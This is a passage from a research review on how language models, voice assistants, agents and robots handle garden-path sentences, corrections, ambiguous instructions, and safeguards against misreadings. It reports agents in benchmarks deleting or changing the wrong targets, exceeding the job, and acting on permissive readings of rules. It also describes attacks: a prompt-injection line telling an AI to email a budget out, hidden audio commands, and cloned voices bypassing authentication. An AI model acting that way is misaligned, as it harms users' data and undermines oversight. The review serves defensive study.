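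The models seem to adapt to the structure that turned out to be correct. In 21 of 22 models, the harder the first garden path was, the less it added to the surprisal of "cried" in the second. Harder sentences may differ in other ways, so Ding also kept the opening fixed up to "the deer" and changed only what followed. More surprising continuations again made the next garden path easier in the three models where Ding had predicted this, and made almost no difference in the two where Ding had predicted no effect.

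Psychologists explain structural priming in two ways, and each explanation fits one of these effects. In the first, a structure stays active after use, which would explain the residue. In the second, people adjust their expectations in proportion to how wrong a prediction was, which would explain the adaptation. In Ding's models, one garden-path sentence produces both effects, so a model can become more likely to write the rejected structure and better prepared to read the correct one.

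Wrong answers to comprehension questions don't show how much residue a rejected reading leaves. The sentences that most often led models to say, wrongly, that the man hunted the deer did not leave the largest residue.

### "Correction: The meeting is on Monday"

Ding then tested facts instead of grammar by giving nine models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control text, the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of the dinner, so the word "Thursday" still appeared, but not as the day of the meeting.

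In eight of the nine models, the corrected statement made the old value more likely than the control did, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats. That multiplies the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by about 1.8 to 10. In the ninth, a Qwen model trained to follow instructions, the corrected statement made the old value less likely.

In the discussion, Ding goes further and says that eight models "still prefer" the old value, but these figures don't establish that. If "Monday" were 100 times as probable as "Thursday" in the control, a pull of 2.3 nats toward "Thursday" would still leave "Monday" 10 times as probable, and the model would nearly always give the right day.

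In most models, the old value also reached the answer by a different route. Ding blocked attention between selected parts of the text to see which connections mattered. In six models, the old value still influenced the answer when the answer could not attend directly to the sentence about Thursday. That influence disappeared only when Ding blocked the later words from attending to that sentence, so those words, including the correction itself, must have passed the old value on. This is plausible because a model has to connect a correction with what it corrects in order to process it. In the other three models, which include the two largest, the answer attended directly to the old statement, much as later text attends to "the deer".

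This part of the study is more tentative than the work on garden paths. The texts came from ten templates. Ding had also predicted a different mechanism and arrived at this explanation after that prediction failed.

### When a fact changes many times

Repeated updates to the same fact in a text can cause errors as well as shifts in probability. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories and asked for the latest value of each. Between 3 and 400 updates, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most wrong answers were old values. Larger models did better, but a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in) made no significant difference. Notes telling the model that earlier values were out of date helped very little.

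People also confuse old and new information, but which one interferes more seems to differ between people and language models. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) found that earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. Studies of people learning word pairs usually find the opposite.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, examined whether a model that answers with an item's old value has lost the current one. In a simple test, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of the right item. In a separate test with dialogues, the researchers trained a classifier to read the current value from the model's internal states. Even when the model answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of about 85 per cent. The model still held the current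 value, but its attention favoured the old ones.

Shifting attention towards the current value corrected many of these errors and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 42 to 89 per cent. This isn't a practical remedy for ordinary conversation, because a separate program had to work out which value was current. Repeating the current value just before the question was simpler and helped all seven models tested, though Llama-3.1-8B reached only 65 per cent.

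Mentioning an old value can mislead a model even when the value is clearly labelled as old. When Guo and colleagues moved a reminder of a past preference closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer 37 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent. GPT-4o never gave the old answer with the reminder in either position. Someone correcting a small model might therefore do better to say "the meeting is on Monday" than "it's on Monday, I no longer mean Thursday", although nobody seems to have compared these wordings directly.

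Newer models do much better on the simple tests. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o returned an old one for 32 of 36 questions, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still often fail on more complicated records. Given logs of 2,048 linked operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported the current state 9 times out of 40 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 18 times. Both got all 40 right when they received the final state directly. But one mistake anywhere in following such a log can make the answer wrong, so these failures are weaker evidence that old values influence the model's answers.

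### Correcting a spoken command

A typist can delete a mistake before sending a message. Gosai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audio MultiChallenge* that a spoken mistake remains audible, so the system has to filter it out. This matters because Ding's results suggest that adding a correction works less well than removing the original words.

Suppose a user asks for an alarm at seven and then says, "No, make it eight." If the assistant's language model behaves like most of those Ding tested, it will give "seven" a somewhat higher probability than if the user had never asked for it. This would change the alarm only if the two times were already almost equally likely. Ding tested open models on written text, not deployed assistants or any action a system took.

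Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. They recorded people making requests, some of whom changed their minds mid-sentence, for example about where to fly. Six voice systems had to respond by calling simulated services for tasks such as booking flights. To pass, a system had to call exactly the right services with all the right details.

| System | All requests passed | Requests with a correction passed |
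|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% |
| Whisper, then GPT-4o | 45% | 18% |

GPT-Realtime did about as well with corrections as without, so its failures probably have more to do with the tasks in general than with the corrections. The drop was largest for the system that turned speech into a transcript before interpreting it. A transcript may lose the change of tone that marks a correction, but the test doesn't isolate this effect. The numbers are also small: the percentages for corrections fit a total of 17 recordings, so 59 and 18 per cent would be ten passes and three, although the paper lists 21 such scenarios.

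A system can make the same mistake by acting too early, even if the old words no longer influence it. Grok called a service before the speaker had finished in about 42 per cent of cases, and GPT-Realtime did so in 11 per cent. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. If a system books a flight to New York before the user changes the destination to Boston, the ticket will be wrong even if the system understands the correction.

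Most of what the user said earlier usually still applies, so discarding all of it would not solve the problem. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent, tested five commercial voice agents with a simulated user who changed requests while the agent was working. The agents had to carry out the new request as well as any earlier ones that still applied, and the best agent delivered only 55 per cent of the required results.

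## Ambiguous instructions given to language models, agents and robots

An instruction can be ambiguous even when the user makes no mistake and doesn't change their mind. In "Delete the files in the folder that I made yesterday", the words "that I made yesterday" can describe either the folder or the files. An agent, meaning a language model that can run commands or operate other software, has to choose one meaning before it deletes anything.

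### One instruction, two sets of files

Brackets show the two parses:

- delete [the files in [the folder that I made yesterday]]
- delete [[the files in the folder] that I made yesterday]

Linguists call it low attachment when a clause attaches to the nearer noun, and high attachment when it attaches to the farther one. Suppose the user made a folder called Drafts yesterday, and it now holds three files.

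| File in Drafts | Who made it, and when | Low attachment | High attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | The user, yesterday | Deleted | Deleted |
| budget.xlsx | The user, last month | Deleted | Kept |
| logo.png | A colleague, last week | Deleted | Kept |

Wrongly choosing high attachment leaves two unwanted files that the user can delete later, but wrongly choosing low attachment may destroy a colleague's work. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) notes that English favours low attachment. Late closure also predicts low attachment, so the usual reading is the more destructive one here.

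The agent can sometimes rule out a reading by checking the facts. If the user made no folder yesterday, they must mean the files made yesterday. The user can also remove the ambiguity by choosing between "was" and "were", since "that was made yesterday" can only describe the folder and "that were made yesterday" only the files.

Language models may be worse than people at using this kind of evidence. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested the same structure in Turkish with sentences that made one attachment more plausible. The models' preferences shifted less than people's and less consistently. They often seemed to reflect a structural bias rather than plausibility.

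### AmbiEnt

To handle the folder instruction safely, an agent has to notice that the instruction has two readings, work out what they are, and ask the user before acting if nothing else shows which one the user meant. A model may be able to do one of these things without the others. For example, it might correctly explain both readings when asked about the sentence, but still start deleting without asking when a user gives the instruction.

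*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested the first two abilities with AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In about a third of the pairs, the answer depends on how one reads them. For example, "There will be more interesting seminars" can mean a larger number of interesting seminars or seminars that are more interesting.

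GPT-4 was the best of the models at writing out the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence, but paid human judges rated its answers correct for only 32 per cent of a sample of 50 examples. Meanings written by linguists scored 89.7 per cent in the same kind of check. When GPT-4 only had to judge true-or-false statements about a meaning, it scored 63.0 per cent, against 50 for guessing. Its answers were also inconsistent. For 76 per cent of the pairs of meanings, it marked as true that the sentence could mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second.

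A third test measured how well a model predicted text that continued each reading. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4. FLAN-T5 did best, at 81.0 per cent, although none of the readings it wrote out had passed the human check. Evidently, a model's text predictions can reflect several readings even when it cannot write them out correctly.

All these models are now old. Structural ambiguity made up less than a tenth of the ambiguous examples that the researchers sorted by type.

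### "Trick or Neat"

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested whether models detect when a small change to a sentence removes its ambiguity. They started with 8 structurally, 16 lexically and 16 phonologically ambiguous sentences, and changed them in up to four ways. Phonologically ambiguous sentences sound like something else, as "ice cream" sounds like "I scream".

| Change | Example | Label |
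|---|---|---|
| None | The man saw the woman with the telescope | Ambiguous |
| Word order | The woman saw the man with the telescope | Ambiguous |
| Synonym | The man saw the woman with the binoculars | Ambiguous |
| Random word | The man saw the woman with the book | Unambiguous |
| Rhyming word | The man saw the woman with the gyroscope | Unambiguous |

In the original sentence, either the man is looking through the telescope or the woman has it. Replacing "telescope" with the random word "book" leaves only one sensible reading, because nobody looks through a book. This method produced 1,529 sentences, and the researchers labelled 671 of them ambiguous. They then used eight different prompts to ask four open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, whether each sentence was ambiguous. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

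| Model | Structural | Lexical | Phonological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 43.6 | 49.1 | 78.1 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 36.0 | 40.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3 | 46.2 | 36.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | 52.5 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

Gemma's lead on the structural sentences doesn't show that it can detect ambiguity, because it called almost every sentence ambiguous. Based on the dataset's counts, always answering "ambiguous" would score about 51 per cent on the structural sentences and 27 per cent on the other two kinds combined, very close to Gemma's results. Always answering "unambiguous" would score about 73 per cent on those other two kinds, so even Qwen's score of 78.1 per cent may reflect little ability to detect words that sound alike.

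The labels are open to dispute, since "with the book" still has two grammatical parses, but this doesn't excuse the low structural scores. Three of the four models scored below 51 per cent, which is what someone going by grammar alone would get by calling every structural sentence ambiguous.

The researchers then looked for signs of ambiguity inside Llama-3 and Gemma. They used 142 variants of the telescope sentence to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input. Using the states at the last noun and the final punctuation mark, the probes identified the ambiguous sentences at least 90 per cent of the time from the fifth layer onwards. At the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, they reached 85 to 90 per cent from the twelfth layer onwards. The models seem to have had the relevant information when they began to answer but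 failed to use it, much as some models answer with an old value even though they still hold the current one.

This comparison probably makes the probes look better than they are. The last noun is often the word that the researchers changed, so a probe could do well just by learning which nouns name things people look through. Probes at the first noun and verb also reached 60 to 70 per cent, although the models had not yet read the last noun. Those scores presumably reflect the mix of sentences in the set, and they are a fairer baseline for the 90 per cent than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A stronger test would train a probe on sentences about telescopes and test it on the folder instruction.

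The models also had trouble listing the possible readings of a sentence. On a set of 120 sentences, only Qwen and Llama gave accurate explanations, and only for the original sentences and the versions with synonyms. One answer was "A mug witnessed a woman using a telescope." Models sometimes repeated the explanation of the original sentence after a synonym had replaced its key word, which suggests that they had memorised a textbook example.

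### Choosing a reading from a picture

Newer models do fairly well when they are given a picture of the scene. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) pairs 700 ambiguous sentences with pictures that each fit one reading. For "a horse and a bird flying", one picture shows both animals flying and the other shows only the bird flying. The model chooses between two or three written readings, so it doesn't have to detect the ambiguity or list the readings itself.

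Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly for 88.9 per cent of the pictures and GPT-5.2 for 83.4 per cent. A stricter score counts a sentence only if the model gets all of that sentence's pictures right, so a model that always picks the same reading scores zero. On this score, Gemini fell to 77.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 to 67.1 per cent. The small Gemma3-4B fell from 51.0 to 9.1 per cent, so its choices mostly did not depend on the pictures.

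Gemini got 88 per cent of sentences like the telescope example fully right, but only 60 per cent of those where "and" or "or" could group the words in more than one way. GPT-5.2 got 31 per cent of the "and" and "or" sentences fully right. Some of the errors may be due to the pictures, which an image generator made, since people matched only about 93 per cent of them to the intended reading.

Without a picture, a model may choose the most common reading of an ambiguous sentence. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 18 ambiguous structures in Chinese and examines this bias in models including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

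### How often agents ask

These tests only require a model to interpret sentences. The largest studies of agents that act on instructions measure whether the agent stops to ask for clarification, but they mostly cover vague or incomplete instructions, not ambiguous sentence structure.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code project, and worded each job in 32 ways. The wordings ranged from fully explicit to naming the target only as something like "the old one". The agents worked in sealed test environments and could act without approval. Each ran inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In the table, "acted wrongly" means the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required.

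| Harness and model | Asked | Acted safely | Acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

In the remaining runs, the agent mostly refused or stopped after making a plan. Wrong actions outnumbered safe ones in every row. The paper's abstract reports wrong actions in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, but those percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted.

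How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the wording fit only one target, 67.9 per cent of the agents' actions were safe. With the vaguest wording, 8.6 per cent were safe and three-quarters hit a wrong target. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would spread to a shared system. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, which danger alone does not.

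*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from longer tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. How often the agents asked depended heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 per cent of runs when operating various software tools, but in 11 per cent when repairing code. The respective rates were 97 and 81 per cent for GPT-5.2, and 50 and 0 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

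Asking helped, though it rarely made up for the whole loss. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all of the software-tool tasks with full instructions, 47 per cent with details missing and 78 per cent when it could also ask. (The researchers counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.)

Pu and colleagues deliberately left out requests with several valid readings, but one of their observations is relevant to such requests. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially troublesome, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail could prompt them to ask. The folder instruction may be riskier still because it looks complete.

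In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ambiguous information with missing information. They rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints (what the agent may do) were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, an exact request to count the lines in a file became a request for a "suitable summary". With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs across five models and four harnesses.

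| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The scoring is harsh on the agents. The zero comes from scoring them on rules nobody had told them. Nobody answered their questions either, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask would usually fail the task. The result for ambiguous constraints is more worrying, because the agents finished 72.3 per cent of those tasks but kept within the rules in only 46.6 per cent of runs. They had some warning that a restriction applied, but often acted on the permissive reading.

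The harness strongly affected how often agents asked for clarification. With NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of the runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent for the other three harnesses. Ji and colleagues also found that Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its maker's own harness as in OpenCode.

There is no clear trend of newer models handling unclear instructions better, partly because each study used different tasks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the five models with full instructions but only fourth with unclear ones, succeeding in 17.0 per cent of runs against 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A test in which questions go unanswered may favour models that guess, and the DeepSeek model in Ji and colleagues' study hardly ever asked questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol's drop suggests that being good at carrying out clear instructions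 doesn't automatically make a model good at handling unclear ones.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions is not enough, according to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026). In its experiments, models told to ask either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier findings that models ask too rarely, especially late in a conversation, and tend to invent missing details when they use tools.

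Li, Wu and Meng instead trained a model with a reward for useful questions:

gain = log P(correct answer | query, user's reply) − log P(correct answer | query).

A separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. Suppose the correct reading of the folder instruction starts at 50 per cent. The reply to "Did you make the folder yesterday, or the files?" might raise it to 95 per cent, a gain of 0.64 in natural log probability, while the reply to "Could you clarify?" might add nothing. A second reward teaches the model to ask only when the query is ambiguous. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest rival method on three sets of ambiguous questions. These called for answers rather than actions, so the model's value for an agent that deletes files is unproven.

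### Robots

A robot can sometimes resolve an ambiguous instruction by checking its surroundings or what it is holding. *A Multimodal Classifier Generative Adversarial Network for Carry and Place Tasks* (2018) gives the example "Move the milk box on the table." "On the table" could mean where the robot should put the box, or it could identify which box the robot should pick up and take somewhere else. A robot that is already holding the box can rule out the second reading.

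Other instructions are ambiguous only in certain scenes. "Pick up the apple" is ambiguous if there are two apples. *CLUE* (2026) describes a way to detect such cases from the attention between words and parts of the image inside a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. Like the probes in "Trick or Neat", this method uses the model's internal activity instead of relying on the model to report a problem.

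After detecting an ambiguity, a robot could ask the user, like the system in *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), or move and look again, which *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) explores. A second look can reveal that one of the "apples" is a tomato, but not which of two real apples the user wants. *AmbiK* (2025), a set of 2,000 paired kitchen instructions, makes a related distinction among ambiguities that depend on personal preference, those that common sense can settle, and those that involve safety.

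AI systems still seem to be weak at detecting ambiguity. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested systems that answer questions about their surroundings and found that they failed to recognise ambiguous or incomplete queries. Larger models, different prompts, reasoning and extra training brought only superficial gains, because the systems relied on cues in the text rather than on visual input. *CLARA* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in vision-language models given vague commands, and more consistent results when the system asked for clarification first. Its tests used images, and it leaves robots for later work.

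### Garden-path commands

There seems to be no published demonstration of a garden-path sentence causing a deployed system to carry out the wrong command, though a thorough search of the security literature could still turn one up. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers on attacks and defences relevant to robots and similar systems. Its summary of the threats includes altered sensor data, hidden triggers planted in a model and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, but no attack based on how a sentence is parsed.

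Structural ambiguity has caused errors in a commercial product, as when Alexa treated a polite "please" as part of a skill's name. But that request still has two complete readings when it ends, unlike a garden-path sentence, which has only one.

A user might give an agent a garden-path command such as "When you archive the invoices stay in the inbox". An agent that kept its first reading would archive the invoices, which the user wanted left in the inbox. GPT-5's results on the chef sentences suggest that an agent could make this mistake, but is less likely to if it reasons before acting.

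Garden-path sentences would also make poor covert attacks, because they tend to mislead bystanders in the same direction as the machine. The most likely exception is speech, because listeners hear a pause that the transcript may leave out. It would also be much simpler for an attacker who can put text in front of an agent to write the command plainly.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone writes a plain command in material that an agent will read while working for somebody else. Suppose notes.txt in the Drafts folder contains a line telling any AI system that opens it to email the budget to an outside address. The line has only one meaning, and the agent understands it but mistakenly obeys it as if it came from the user.

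Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both distinguish this problem from the one they study, in which an honest user gives an incomplete or unclear instruction. The remedies also differ. Asking "Did you mean the folder or the files?" could clarify the original request, which came from the right person but had two readings. It would not help with the line in notes.txt, which needs a rule about whose instructions count.

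Ambiguous instructions and prompt injection can make each other worse. An agent told only to "sort out the files in Drafts" has to search those files for hints about what to do, and it can mistake an injected line for one. Pu and colleagues warn that people who trust agents to work through ambiguity will also give them more permissions, so an agent that obeys the wrong text could do more damage.

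## Thresholds, confirmation and other safeguards, and what they cost

A question such as "Did you mean the folder or the files?" can catch several kinds of misreading, from a misheard name to a misparsed sentence. Ignoring weak matches, checking the speaker's voice and getting a second program's interpretation can also catch more than one kind. Each safeguard acts at a particular point between hearing the sound and carrying out the action, and each sometimes blocks or delays something the user wanted.

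### Observe, orient, decide, act

Bispham sorts the safeguards using the OODA loop, a model from military theory associated with John Boyd. It describes each side in a conflict as repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In a voice assistant, audio capture by the microphone corresponds to observing, speech recognition and intent classification to orienting, dialogue management to deciding, and the assistant's action or reply to acting.

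| Step | Safeguard | Bispham's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Owner stays with the device | Strong, but only against plain speech |
| Observe | Changes to how the microphone captures sound | Strong, but only against silent commands |
| Observe | Access controls, voice authentication, checks for a live speaker | Weak |
| Orient | Confidence thresholds, restricted vocabulary, attack detectors, training on attacks, altering the input | Weak |
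| Decide | None | – |
| Act | None | – |

The ratings are her judgement of the research up to 2020, not measurements. She rates every safeguard as weak at the orient step, where misreadings happen.

Bispham and colleagues left the decide step empty because the dialogue managers of the time acted on whatever interpretation they received. They overlooked confirmation questions, which belong at that step and which Alexa was already asking in 2018. But the Oregon recording supports their reasoning, because the "right" that Alexa took for a confirmation passed through the same recogniser and classifier as the mistaken command.

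The loop also lets one device's reply become another's input. Bispham describes a Google Home whose spoken answer triggered a nearby Amazon Echo. The Echo's answer then triggered the Google Home again, and the exchange could have continued endlessly.

One safeguard that Bispham rates as weak is a controlled natural language, which removes ambiguity in advance by limiting people to words and sentence forms with a single meaning each. In speech, words with different meanings can still sound alike. Kaljurand and Alumäe, whom Bispham cites, give the example of Pii, an Estonian place name that a phone's calculator may mistake for the number pi. They recommend leaving out homophones that could fill the same place in a sentence. Other researchers invented ROILA, a language for talking to robots whose words all sound clearly different. These measures suit a trained operator giving military orders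 to a robot much better than they suit a cook, and a recogniser can still match a sound from outside the vocabulary to a permitted word.

### A threshold on an ordinary day

A confidence threshold makes a system ignore input that scores too low. Developers can sometimes set the threshold themselves. For example, a caller-recognition service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accepts any whole number from 0 to 100, according to its developer page *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

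Suppose an assistant scores every utterance from 0 to 1 for how well it matches a command. In one day, a household gives it 50 commands, and it picks up 5,000 other remarks from conversation and television. Both counts are invented.

| Score | Commands | Background remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 1 | 4,995 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Above 0.9 | 44 | 1 |

The developer is choosing between two thresholds:

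| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances | Share of actions nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 5 of 5,000 (0.1%) | 5 of 54 (9.3%) |
| 0.9 | 6 of 50 (12%) | 1 of 5,000 (0.02%) | 1 of 45 (2.2%) |

Background remarks outnumber commands a hundred to one, so even with a false acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent, about one action in eleven is a mistake. Raising the threshold prevents four of these mistakes but makes users repeat five commands. That is probably worthwhile if the mistakes send messages, but not if they only turn on lights. SkillFence's cut-off for similar names involved the same trade-off.

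One remark scores above 0.9 and passes both thresholds. If it scored 0.97, a threshold of 0.98 would stop it, but might also reject half the genuine commands. A wrong match that scores higher than every genuine command would pass any threshold that lets genuine commands through. The score measures only how well the input fits the system's available options, which is why the toy bank classifier gave the currant question such a high score. An attacker who can test phrases in advance will keep the ones with high scores, so a threshold is less effective against attacks than against accidents.

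Even a very rare error adds up across a large company's customers. If an assistant gets one command in a million dangerously wrong, a household that gives 50 commands a day can expect one such error about every 55 years. Alexa had passed a billion commands a month by 2018, and at a billion commands the same error rate would produce 1,000 dangerous errors a month.

Errors can also happen on many devices at once. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a hidden command in a popular online video. If the video played near two million devices and one in a thousand accepted the command, 2,000 devices would act on it.

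### The defences of 2016

Carlini and colleagues also tested ways to stop their own distorted commands. The first was to have the device beep, vibrate or flash whenever it accepts a command. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to hide the beep, because drowning it out could take a startlingly loud noise and cancelling it with an opposing sound wave was almost impossible, even in a simplified model that favoured the attacker. However, the owner might get used to the beep and stop noticing it.

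A device could instead ask the speaker to confirm. A fixed reply such as "yes" offers little protection, because an attacker can hide that in the recording too. The researchers considered audio CAPTCHAs, which are spoken puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. When they played Google's recogniser 50 puzzles from each of two systems then in use, it transcribed more than two-thirds of one set perfectly and more than half of the other. They expected the puzzles to get harder to design as recognisers improved. Such puzzles also don't prevent ordinary recognition errors. If a device hears "leeks" as "leaks", the speaker can solve the puzzle without correcting the mistake.

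A third defence randomly discarded part of the sound before recognition. Distorted commands are already barely recognisable, so the researchers hoped that a small loss would make them unrecognisable while normal speech could still be recognised.

| Share of the sound kept | Distorted commands transcribed correctly | Loss of accuracy on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.74% | – |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06% |
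| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35% |

The setting that people could tolerate let through more than a quarter of the distorted commands.

The best-known result came from a detector trained to tell distorted commands from normal speech. It caught 99.8 per cent of the distorted commands and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the normal ones, but the researchers had made the training and test commands with the same method. When they tried 51 commands made with their stronger method, which assumed full knowledge of the recogniser, the detector caught only 69.3 per cent, even though they had not designed these commands to avoid detection.

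False alarms also rose, with the detector flagging 0.8 per cent of recordings from 569 people with various accents, or about five people. Even the original 0.2 per cent is high if attacks are rare. If one command in a million were an attack (an invented rate), the detector would, at 0.2 per cent, reject about 2,000 genuine commands for each attack it stopped.

Later research supports this caution. *WaveGuard* (2021) reports that many defences for speech recognisers had not been thoroughly tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. It warns that testing only against attackers who ignore the defence gives "a false sense of security". *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) tested defences that alter the sound before a system identifies the speaker, using both ordinary attacks and attacks rebuilt to get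 around the defences. The defences helped to varying degrees against the ordinary attacks, and the rebuilt attacks were not always stronger, so a defence can sometimes survive. But a detection rate measured on known attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence will detect the next one, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that their own defences offered no proof of security.

These defences also rely on traces of tampering, and many misreadings leave none. For example, a person who says "your card is an ace" in a normal voice hasn't altered the sound. Bispham notes that Zhang and colleagues, who proposed compressing audio to remove computed changes, said their method would not work on a natural recording.

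### Checking who is speaking

Voice authentication compares a speaker's voice with a stored profile. It is the only safeguard in Bispham's review that applies in principle to plain speech, silent commands and every kind of disguised command. It would stop a television from ordering anything, but it would also refuse a guest who wants to turn on a light.

Voice authentication protects against other people's commands, but it does not check what the speaker meant. If a customer asks their own bank's skill what a currant is, the voice matches and the skill still reads out a balance. The Oregon couple's voices might have passed too, since the conversation that Alexa misread was theirs.

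Voice authentication was also unreliable at verifying speakers. Bispham cites research by Kwak and colleagues that found 80 to 90 per cent accuracy in background noise when the threshold was loose enough for users to tolerate. She also cites a 2017 BBC report of a man getting past HSBC's voice check on his brother's account.

Cloned voices have made this worse. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a current system that wrongly accepted human impostors only 0.01 per cent of the time. Copies from all three voice-cloning programs tested got past it at high rates, and 10 to 30 minutes of recorded speech was enough to make them. The 0.01 per cent figure is accurate, but only for human impostors, much as the detector's 99.8 per cent applied to familiar attacks.

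A stricter threshold is not an easy remedy, because the system gave clones similarity scores close to those of genuine speakers. Two recordings of the same person typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the clones averaged more than 0.55. A cut-off just above the clones' scores would start to reject genuine users whose recordings scored lower than usual, and a slightly better clone would still pass.

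*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites a test in which the speech-synthesis program Bert-VITS2 got past systems set for high security up to 82.7 per cent of the time. The test mostly fed audio in digitally, so the rate could be lower for cloned speech played through a loudspeaker into a microphone.

A system can also check that the voice comes from a live person. One method that Bispham reviews detected 90.2 per cent of synthesised voices in a small set of recordings. Another has the owner wear a device that senses the vibrations of their speech. These vibrations are harder to fake from across a room, but having to wear a device removes much of the convenience of talking to a speaker.

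The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards agency, set requirements for signing in to government services and prohibit voice comparison as a biometric check. Two large vendors have also withdrawn their products. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for the company's cloud service, and AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 for Amazon's. The companies may have had commercial reasons, so the withdrawals are weak evidence that cloning defeated the technology.

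### When two interpreters agree

Another safeguard is to have two systems interpret the same input and act only if they agree. Bispham borrows the idea from network security, where defenders run different programs that do the same job, so that an input crafted to fool one is less likely to fool the other. If the two systems disagreed, her assistant would block the command and warn the user aloud. She suggested FlexSR for checking words and translation for checking meaning.

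The benefit depends on how often the second system repeats the first one's mistakes:

P(both wrongly accept) = P(first wrongly accepts) × P(second wrongly accepts, given that the first did).

Suppose each system alone wrongly accepts 100 of 10,000 background remarks (invented numbers again). If their errors are unrelated, requiring both to accept a remark lets through only about one. If they share half their errors, 50 get through. But if each system also rejects 4 of 100 genuine commands, requiring agreement rejects 4 when they are the same commands and 8 when they are all different. A second system whose errors differ from the first's therefore blocks more background remarks but also rejects more genuine commands.

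Two speech recognisers are most likely to disagree when an error comes from a peculiarity of one of them. For example, a comparison with Whisper's transcript could have exposed the errors caused by noise computed for Wav2Vec 2.0, and a comparison with Zoom's could have exposed the false instruction inserted into the voice assistant's transcript. An attacker who knew about the second recogniser could look for a sound that fools both, which is harder but may be possible.

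Agreement between two systems is much weaker evidence that they are right when the ambiguity is in the language. Two recognisers with no context will probably both write "call" for "coal". Two language models may both attach "that I made yesterday" to the folder and conclude that the man hunted the deer. Bispham's translation check had the same weakness with "bill of an anchor".

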